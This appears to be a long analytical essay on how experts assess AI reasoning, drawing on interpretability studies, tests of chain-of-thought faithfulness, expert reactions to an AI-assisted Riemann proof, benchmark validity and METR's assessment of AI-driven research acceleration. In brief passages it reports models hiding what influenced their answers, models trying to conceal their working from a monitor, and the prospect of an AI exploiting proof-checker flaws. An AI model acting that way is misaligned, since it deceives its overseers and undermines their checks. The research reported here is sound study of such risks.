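*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) used a task that no model could have memorised. A model has to reconstruct a random logical formula one term at a time. At each step it gets the correct earlier terms and some new examples, and it has to cancel out the effect of the earlier terms to find the next one. Both small and frontier models became much less likely to find the next term as the formula grew. This decline disappeared when they could write and run code.

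The model starts every step of this test from correct terms, so an earlier mistake can't affect a later step. But later steps involve more arithmetic, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake within each one. Giving the model the code tool is the right way to test what an AI agent with a computer can do. Shojaee and colleagues were asking what the network can do by itself, and it still does badly on long calculations.

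### How a model adds two numbers

Researchers can use altered puzzles to show that a method fails, but they have to guess what the method was. They can also look inside a language model, because they can record and change every number in the network. The simplest approach is to look for a pattern of activity that correlates with some fact, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. This is only a correlation, so the network might contain the information without using it.

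Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activity and seeing how the answer changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced activity that seemed to represent Texas with the activity for California, it answered Sacramento. The model must therefore have used the state as an intermediate step rather than only linking "Dallas" with "Austin".

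A single unit in the network usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a second network to imitate the parts of Claude they wanted to study. The second network has far more units, but only a few are active at once, so each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as numbers that end in 6. The researchers then ran a prompt and traced which of these units, called features, influenced which others on the way to the answer. This gave them a diagram of these influences, which they simplified by hand and tested by suppressing or boosting features in Claude itself.

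When Claude added 36 and 59, the diagram had two main paths running side by side. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits to compute that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together, these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

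This method is hard to classify as either calculation or memory. The last-digit path works like a table of memorised sums, but the school method also relies on memorised sums, since most people remember that 6 + 9 is 15. Claude seems to use the same table outside arithmetic problems, for example to predict the year a numbered journal volume came out.

Knowing the method also lets us predict how it would fail, which a list of right answers would not. The rough estimate only has to be within five of the true total. If it were further off, the last digit would still be right but the answer would be wrong by ten.

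The study covered very little of what Claude does. Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts, the diagrams captured only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to understand one. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model, even by 2025 standards, and adding two numbers is much simpler than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders can't study the leading closed models this way, because companies let them send prompts but not inspect the network. Shojaee and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own study.

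Researchers outside the companies mostly use models whose weights are public. For example, in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. By changing one word at a time, they found some neurons that responded to specific content, such as a painting or a city, and others that responded to the abstract structure of the problem. When they disturbed these neurons, they found that the content neurons mattered most for making the models' answers resemble people's. Correlation alone would not have shown this, because the models also had abstract representations.

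Abstract representations may still help models get the right answer. Studdiford and Lupyan measured the effect on how closely the models matched people, who were right only 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, but both resembled people less than some weaker models did.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading a model's written reasoning is much easier than tracing its features, but Claude's account of how it did addition shows that researchers can't assume such reasoning is accurate. Claude gave that account after it had answered. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers might be more reliable, because the model can use it to work out the answer.

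Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

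These results are a poor guide to harder problems. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it has more trouble keeping track of a long calculation that way. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was hard enough to require written working, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the working. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model needs it to get the answer.

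Even unfaithful text can show what a model tried. Shojaee and colleagues extracted every complete solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote down while working on their puzzles. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found correct solutions later, and beyond the point of collapse it found none. This analysis only requires checking the moves, so it doesn't matter whether Claude's comments about them were accurate.

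People also misreport their reasons. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Since people can reason and still often explain themselves wrongly, a model's false explanation doesn't prove that it didn't reason. But because explanations can be false, a lawyer or an engineer shouldn't accept a model's explanation as proof of how it reached an answer.

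### Comparing models with people

Several researchers think comparisons between people and models are often unfair to the models. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a machine can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, and that researchers should put people and machines under the same constraints before comparing them. Andrew Lampinen later found a clear example in work on deeply nested sentences. In an earlier experiment, the people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave a large model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people had.

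The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two mistakes in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). Researchers may decide that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, without checking whether something else caused the failure. They may also dismiss a success because the model did not solve the problem as a person would. Rejecting Claude's answer of 95 because Claude hadn't carried the 1 would be the second mistake.

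People also make mistakes on altered problems. Studdiford and Lupyan asked what happens to soup on a table when someone turns on the stove. The better of the two options is that it gets colder, but many people and models got this wrong, although they did well when the soup was on the stove. People also found it easier to reason about someone who turns around south of Chicago than south of a painting. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, and even defended them, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention.

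Mitchell agrees that tests should be fair but worries more about false successes. A bar exam score is some evidence of a person's legal skill partly because nobody can memorise a large part of the internet before taking the exam. The same score from a language model may not predict the same skill. Mitchell recommends the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals, who can't ask their subjects to explain themselves either and who spend years learning to design controls that rule out simpler explanations of a success.

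Mitchell also argues that models make bizarre mistakes that people wouldn't make, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, models and people found the same everyday problems hard but made opposite mistakes on riddles. Sharing a weakness with people doesn't make a model much more trustworthy. If a hospital is deciding whether to trust a model with a calculation, it matters little that many doctors would also get it wrong, unless doctors would otherwise do the calculation.

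The two sides mostly want the same experiments. Firestone's argument supports retesting a model that fails, with clearer instructions or more room to work, as Apple's puzzles required. Early claims about analogies needed the harder tests that Mitchell's argument supports, in which a model that succeeds has to do so again with new surface details and fewer clues. Fascendini and colleagues' riddles still need to be run with extended reasoning switched on.

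### Reasoning without a known mechanism

Some critics go further and hold that we shouldn't say a model reasons until we know the mechanism that produces its answers, but this can't be right as a general rule. We don't doubt that mathematicians reason, even though nobody can trace how a mathematician's brain finds a proof in nearly as much detail as Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model does a sum. A model could also have a suitable mechanism that nobody has found.

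Knowing how a model works wouldn't necessarily settle the argument either. Researchers know roughly how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, but people can still disagree over whether to call it reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan would call much of it pattern matching, but they believe that everyday human reasoning is largely pattern matching too, in which case the label does little to distinguish models from people.

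A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. Fascendini and colleagues cite Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 treated correct output as only the first step towards explaining intelligent behaviour. If we don't know the mechanism, we have to judge from behaviour how far a success will carry over to new cases, and that judgment can be wrong. Behaviour can still rule out some explanations. Claude can't have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed, and GPT-5.4 is unlikely to have memorised hundreds of sequences in a scrambled alphabet.

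Behavioural tests can't easily reveal a fault that no one has thought to test for. The network that looked for rulers would have passed any number of tests with photographs from the same collection. A doctor could have found the problem by covering up the rulers, but only after suspecting that they mattered. Tracing the network's features might have revealed its use of rulers to someone who had never thought of it. That is a good reason to try to understand a model's mechanism even when it gets every answer right.

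## How far a field predicts an expert's verdict

If disciplinary differences drive the disputes about AI, experts from different fields should disagree even when they look at the same evidence. Most of the disputes can't be used to test this, because experts from different fields were also judging different tasks and models. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closer to a test, since everyone who commented on it had the same Lean code and the same short statement from Alpöge.

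### Three reactions to the Riemann proof

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, bet on the day of the release that the proof would stand. He warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit flaws in Lean to prove something false, but he saw no sign of that here. He expected mathematicians to be satisfied only once they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which would probably take years. (His title makes fun of critics who call language models "stochastic parrots".)

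Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought many people had misread it. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have found the proof alone. The work also depended on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of formalised mathematics, and a field like medicine has no counterpart to either. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but didn't carry over to much else.

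Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, saw the proof as an alarm. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods to work for anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet weapons-grade but might become so through the same process.

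The table sorts these claims by the blank they fill in Tao's template: what an AI can do, at what cost, with how much supervision, how often, and how well.

| Blank | Marcus | Aaronson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Extensive and expert | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Correctness | Doesn't dispute it | Bets that the proof will stand | Treats it as settled |
| Quality | Very long, with no new techniques so far | Mathematicians still have to extract the ideas | Not discussed |
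| Tasks | Mathematics, with doubtful transfer to other fields | Other famous problems may fall soon too | Anything with a definite test |
| Cost and success rate | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Most of the cells don't conflict. Someone could believe that the proof is correct, that Claude needed Alpöge, that nobody yet understands the argument, and that the episode is a warning.

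On quality, however, Marcus and Alpöge disagree about a fact, namely whether the proof contains new ideas. Marcus had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in it. Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes one of the ideas he started from as "new and shocking" and credits Claude with dozens of surprises after that. For instance, Claude suggested handling a sum over the whole numbers up to X by chaining together √X copies of a certain construction, or a thousand copies when X is a million. Number theorists can settle whether this is new, and Alpöge's account is the better evidence until they do. Marcus also took Alpöge's joke about 250,000 pages at face value.

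Whether Claude needed Alpöge is harder to settle. In Anthropic's earlier attempt, which ended in a lesser result, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches. The people overseeing it did little more than tell it to keep going, Scientific American reports. Claude got much further with an expert's guidance than with encouragement, which supports Marcus. But Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced in October, after that attempt, so Claude may also have had better ideas to build on.

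The dispute over transfer extends beyond mathematics, the only field the template covers. Marcus and Yudkowsky both think AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, but they disagree about how much important work is like that. Marcus is thinking of medicine, business and robotics, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research. METR's November results give each some support, since models did much better on checkable coding tasks than on designing AI evaluations.

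Yudkowsky's point about naming the problem in advance answers the common objection that AI companies boast about whichever famous problems turn out to be easy. But a famous test may not measure what people hope it measures. Deep Blue is a good reply to Yudkowsky because people had long treated chess as a test of intelligence too. The comparison fits Claude less well, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also writes software and legal briefs.

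The reactions also do not match what one would expect from the experts' fields. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asks mainly about supervision, tools and commercial value, though one might expect him to ask how Claude found the proof. He touches on that only in the remark about brute force that goes with his chess comparison. Tao, a mathematician, had asked about supervision months earlier.

Mathematicians also disagree with each other. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) writes that autonomous AI systems now do many things that previously only trained mathematicians could do, often faster and better. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) holds that machines produce "a real but narrow part of mathematics", and that this part was always a residue of the work rather than its product. Baker and Collas differ on how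 much of mathematics consists of proving theorems, though they might agree about every theorem an AI has proved.

### Surveys that compare groups of experts

Three commentators and two mathematicians are too few to show whether field matters. The largest relevant survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists on 68 forecasts about AI's progress and effects. Four groups make six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level.

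Chance alone would produce about 20. The excess may mean little, because the 68 forecasts came from the same people, who often answered one question for several dates. The panel is good evidence against a large gap between these occupations but only weak evidence against a small one, because the groups were small. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports groups of 57 to 97 people in the survey's second round. With about 60 people in each of two groups, a test has an 80% chance of finding a difference only if it is roughly half a standard deviation or more.

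That round asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert said 10% by the end of 2027 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. Alpöge and Claude had their proof 14 months after that round. The four groups had given similar answers, so an expert's field did not predict whether they saw it coming.

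The experts' written explanations suggest that different readings of "substantially assist" better explain the spread. Murphy and colleagues found that people with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while people with low forecasts wanted a contribution that humans probably could not have made without it. Some also gave low numbers for the early dates because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. Within each occupation, these experts differed over how to fill in Tao's blanks for supervision and acceptance.

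Severin Field found larger gaps between groups in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The survey went to 1,090 people who work on AI, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 3.57 on the statement that existing machine learning methods can produce an AI that outdoes the best human scientists, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

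The gap between safety researchers and academics is about one standard deviation on the first question and nearly one and a half on the second. However, all nine of the safety researchers' published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests the survey included only seven of them. Most came from one fellowship programme on AI safety, which people are more likely to join if they already worry about AI. The safety researchers and academics also have different jobs within one field, so the survey can't show what difference it makes to be a linguist or a lawyer.

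Field attributes some of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think that others overstate the risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and worried people may read more about safety. Giving participants a short article on AI risk barely changed their views.

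Two 2026 studies compare academic fields, though neither asks experts what AI can do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked scientists to rate research ideas and found social scientists more tolerant of improbable ideas than biomedical researchers. It also trained AI models to predict the ratings. A model trained for biology predicted biologists' feasibility ratings with 62.1% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for a general model. This is direct evidence that fields judge by different standards, but the difference is modest.

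*The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) reports that about 68% of arts students thought AI had improved their independent thinking, compared with just over half of those in education and law. The study suggests that the disciplines' different ideas about knowledge explain this, but the students may instead have used AI for different work.

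None of these surveys isolates the effect of discipline. That would require experts from several fields, with similar experience of the models, to judge the same outputs by the same written criteria. Ideally, each expert would judge work from the other fields as well as their own.

### Disagreement among psychiatrists

A Stanford study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), used nearly that design, but with only one profession. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the answers. The psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as empathy and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

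They agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Answers about suicide caused more disagreement than answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Those correlations overstate how much the psychiatrists usually disagreed. If most answers are about equally good, even small differences between raters will produce a low correlation. On average, each psychiatrist's score was about half a point from the mean of the three, close to the average distance when two give a 4 and the third gives a 3.

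The disagreement was much larger, and very consistent, on whether the chatbot made its own limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.

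Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies. One put safety first, one asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third emphasised culture. The evidence for this is strongest on the chatbot's limits and weaker on harm, because a high harm score means a good answer in one passage of the paper and a dangerous answer in another. It is therefore unclear whether the strictest psychiatrist found the answers unusually harmful or unusually safe.

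When the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, the audience also split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. This makes it less likely that the three people were just an odd sample.

The psychiatrists therefore disagreed even though they shared a profession, a rubric and a set of answers. Differences in training may still explain some of the disagreement, since the researchers chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical backgrounds. No lawyers or engineers rated the answers, so the study can't show whether experts from different professions disagree more than psychiatrists do with each other. The researchers add that the psychiatrists' opinions about whether AI should offer mental health support at all probably affected their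 scores.

Better questions would remove some of the disagreement. The psychiatrists could hardly disagree about whether an answer contains the words "I am an AI". They would still disagree about whether it should contain them, which is a dispute about what chatbots ought to do rather than what they can do. Jafari and colleagues are right that averaging the scores would hide this disagreement.

### Explanations other than discipline

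An expert's earlier opinions can predict their verdict better than their field does. In May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane, Marcus (2026) called the result "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* and told readers to check the fine print. A reader of that post could have largely predicted his reaction to the Riemann proof six months later. Yudkowsky's reaction was equally predictable. This doesn't show that either of them is biased, because the same caveat or warning could be correct in both cases.

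Prior views look more like bias when people accept weaker evidence than usual for a claim they welcome. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes how many people spread a supposed debunking of the Riemann proof. Anyone could rerun the checks on the proof, so the debunking needed unusually good evidence. But some people may have shared it without knowing about the checks, which would be ignorance rather than bias.

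Money and reputation may also influence experts' verdicts. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and Marcus presents the proof as confirming his 2024 prediction that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. But people with a stake in AI don't always exaggerate. After an OpenAI announcement, Noam Brown, who works there, said "We still haven't solved math" and that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics (The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him). The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also found no consistent gap between industry professionals and other experts. The heads of the leading AI companies expected much faster progress than the median panellist, so any effect of stakes may be concentrated among them, though optimists may also be more likely to start AI companies.

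Experience with the tools may also affect an expert's verdict. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone changed their minds after trying them. Those who tried a model and gave up on it would be less likely to appear in such an article, so the article doesn't show how often use changes people's views.

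Much of the apparent effect of discipline probably comes from how easily experts can check AI's answers. A mathematician can use the proof checker Lean, whereas a lawyer has to read the cases. If the two swapped jobs, each might soon adopt the other's opinion of AI. If so, an expert's field would still predict their verdict, but because of the work they do rather than how they were trained to weigh evidence. No study has had experts swap jobs to test this, and the surveys don't record how easily respondents can check AI's work.

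### What changed experts' minds

Argument alone has a poor record of resolving such disagreements. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were worried experts suggested by staff at the study's funder and members of the effective altruism community. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" with outstanding records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading and debating, and the worried group spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

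The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed about capability. The worried group gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. They disagreed about what would happen next, and partly about evidence. The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The institute leaves open whether professional training explains this difference. It also found that whether their peers changed their minds would strongly influence members of both groups.

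Scholars who work with their opponents on less speculative questions seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

Demonstrations have changed some minds much faster. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported Kevin Buzzard's view that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. By November he was publishing advice on how to check AI-written proofs millions of lines long. He had been right about the filler, which the proof checker Lean rejects. Aaronson had already stopped trusting long forecasts by the evening before the Riemann announcement. When someone at dinner asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, he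 answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, which confines the real parts of the nontrivial zeros to between 1/8 and 7/8.

Buzzard and Aaronson are used to treating one valid proof as decisive, so their training may have helped them change their minds quickly. But the forecasting institute's sceptics, whose backgrounds were very different, also said demonstrations would shift their views. They had been debating an event that nobody can demonstrate safely, which may explain their stubbornness better than distrust of evidence.

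A single demonstration can also lead people to change their estimates too much. A week after the Riemann proof, the chance on prediction markets that someone would resolve the P versus NP problem before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50%. (The problem is whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the new price an overreaction.

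## How the choice of evidence skews capability assessments

How much a single demonstration should count depends on what someone has to decide. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a company's computers each time it tries. Nobody would hire it as a security tester. But if its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

so an attacker who can afford 200 attempts will almost certainly get in.

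Now suppose another agent runs the company's payroll, which takes ten steps, and gets each step right 98% of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

so nearly one payroll in five would contain a mistake. The first agent is dangerous although it nearly always fails, and the second isn't ready to work alone although it nearly always gets a step right. (Programmers use the same formulas for pass@k and pass^k.)

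The attacker also needs to recognise a success and be able to tolerate the failures. Both are easy with a break-in. A chemist who gets 200 drug designs from a model, one of which works, might need years in the laboratory to find it.

Real attempts are often not independent. The 2% could be an average over many companies, with the agent always breaking into one in 50 and never into the rest. In that case, 200 attempts on a randomly chosen company would have only a 2% chance of at least one success. If half the companies were immune and the agent had a 4% chance per attempt against the others, that chance would be about 50%. A defender might also notice the first few attempts and fix the weakness.

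In the payroll example, dependence between steps could raise or lower the share of payrolls the agent gets right. If the agent's mistakes all fell in the few payrolls it misunderstood from the start, up to 98% of payrolls would be correct. But if testers had measured the 98% on isolated steps, the agent might do worse late in a real job, when it has more to keep track of.

A short test can miss the first agent's ability. A tester who gave it 20 independent attempts would have a 67% chance of seeing no success at all, and would need 149 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 2%. Low reliability therefore doesn't rule out danger. One success doesn't justify deployment either, because an employer needs a success rate high enough to offset the losses from failures. If a failure loses 50 times as much as a success gains, the agent has to succeed just over 98% of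 the time for the employer to break even.

### Best results and averages

People who choose AI tools sometimes take a good published score as a sign that a tool will perform well in everyday work. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes five tools that managers in the radiology department of a major US hospital assessed in 2019. All five had scored highly against labels provided by qualified experts but performed poorly in the hospital's own pilot studies.

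The managers came to doubt the labels. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an x-ray of the hand, which doctors do by finding the closest match in a medical atlas. Doctors use different atlases, and the same radiologist may read the same x-ray differently on another day. Further tests can do little to settle who is right, so a high score shows only that the tool agrees with the doctors who wrote the labels. The tools also lacked much of the information radiologists use. The breast cancer tool classified a single mammogram, whereas radiologists normally combine several sources.

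Lebovitz and colleagues call the experts' recorded answers "know-what" and their ways of dealing with uncertainty "know-how". Their study covered one hospital and looked at image classifiers rather than language models, so it can't show how often this happens. But the problem with labels applies to any test that uses experts' opinions as the answer key. For example, the three psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot answers would each have produced a different key.

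Impressive scores also spread more widely than ordinary ones. Lebovitz and colleagues point to economists who used a dataset of the highest scores reported for each type of problem to forecast which jobs AI will automate. Those scores may be far higher than what a typical employer would get.

An average can mislead even when it covers every case. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, describe a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another example, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but it missed several cancers that all six found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might have replaced its radiologists with the system, even though using both would have caught more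 cancers.

Averages can also lead people to dismiss an ability, as Scientific American's "C–" for AI mathematics might have done. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems sounds even worse, although those problems were all unsolved. That average can help a mathematician decide whether to pay for an attempt at a similar problem, but it is the wrong measure of whether AI can resolve open problems at all.

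### What computers can grade

Tests are much cheaper to run when a computer can mark the answers. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences up to 2024. At least 81.3% relied partly on exact matching, which compares each answer with an answer key, and 40.7% used nothing else. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

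Most of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. A convenient source of questions can also change what a test measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

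The percentages that depend on judgment are rough. When two reviewers looked at the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also predates the newest tests of agents, which use more realistic tasks.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks with the same label rank models similarly. If "reasoning" benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings should be closer to each other than to those from "knowledge" benchmarks, but often they were not. In some cases, rankings were more similar between benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, than between benchmarks meant to test the same ability. Rankings from one well-known test of social bias were closer to those from the reasoning tests than to those from other tests of bias.

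Reasoning and knowledge could still be different abilities whose scores correlate because larger models tend to be better at both. But if the two scores nearly always rise together, a high reasoning score is weak evidence of anything beyond general ability. Desai and colleagues' study of what tests measure was also limited, because they had to leave out benchmarks that need human graders or involve more than one exchange.

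The bias can make AI look better or worse than it is. As with METR's time horizons, scores on tasks that computers can grade probably overstate how well models would do in a whole job. Benchmarks could also miss something a model is good at because nobody has found a way to score it.

### Weak elicitation, visible errors and missing causes

A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model had a fair chance to show it. GPT-6 Astra didn't have that chance in the standard ARC-AGI-3 run, because the software discarded its hidden reasoning. Answer formats can cause a similar problem. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, a way of writing data for computers, which can be hard for a model to produce. They recommend testing formatting separately and letting the model try again, so that a misplaced bracket doesn't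 count as a failure of reasoning.

Testers should choose how much effort to put into elicitation based on who would use the ability. A single prompt may be a fair test of what a casual user would get, but it is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do in six months. Outsiders may be especially likely to underestimate what AI companies can do with their own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks the companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as the public does. That is a loose guess, but even a hundredfold difference could turn many failures into successes.

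Defenders of a model can abuse this argument by blaming every failure on the prompt. Testers can reasonably respond by setting a budget in advance, improving the set-up until the score stops rising or the money runs out, and then reporting what they tried. Continued failure would still not prove that the model lacks the ability, but it would show that any such ability is hard to draw out within that budget.

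In law, the most visible errors can draw attention away from everything else. Anyone who judged all the reasoning in the *Fletcher* brief by its made-up quotations would also have dismissed its due process argument, although the court had already thrown out the sanctions partly on a similar ground.

Waiting until the cause of a change is known can be just as misleading, because people can measure the change accurately long before they agree on what caused it. This has happened with the speed of AI research at Anthropic.

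### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use their own models to help develop the next ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this has sped up development at Anthropic. METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. It did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores for them.

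*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a team weighed the evidence on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks. Most of the team concluded that the pace was about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

| Evidence | Result | METR's view of it |
|---|---|---|
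| Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks | Rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The main public measurement |
| The same scores under other statistical assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of the alternatives fit about equally well |
| The index with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |
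| Informal polls of staff | About 12 times faster at their own work | Very loose evidence |
| Records of computing power used in training | No faster growth that would explain the change | Confidently rules this out as the cause |
| Internal measures of progress and forecasts | Redacted | Includes much of the most informative evidence |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty from the choice of models and assumptions, so METR's overall range is wider. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may also be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. METR's evidence about Anthropic therefore has the same bias as most benchmarks.

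The polls and the main estimate seem to conflict, but they measure different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how they could both be true. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power in training. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, it would have to triple to double the overall pace of progress. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power grows as before, tripling the pace takes nine times as much work from researchers. Under other assumptions, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because the easiest improvements come first.

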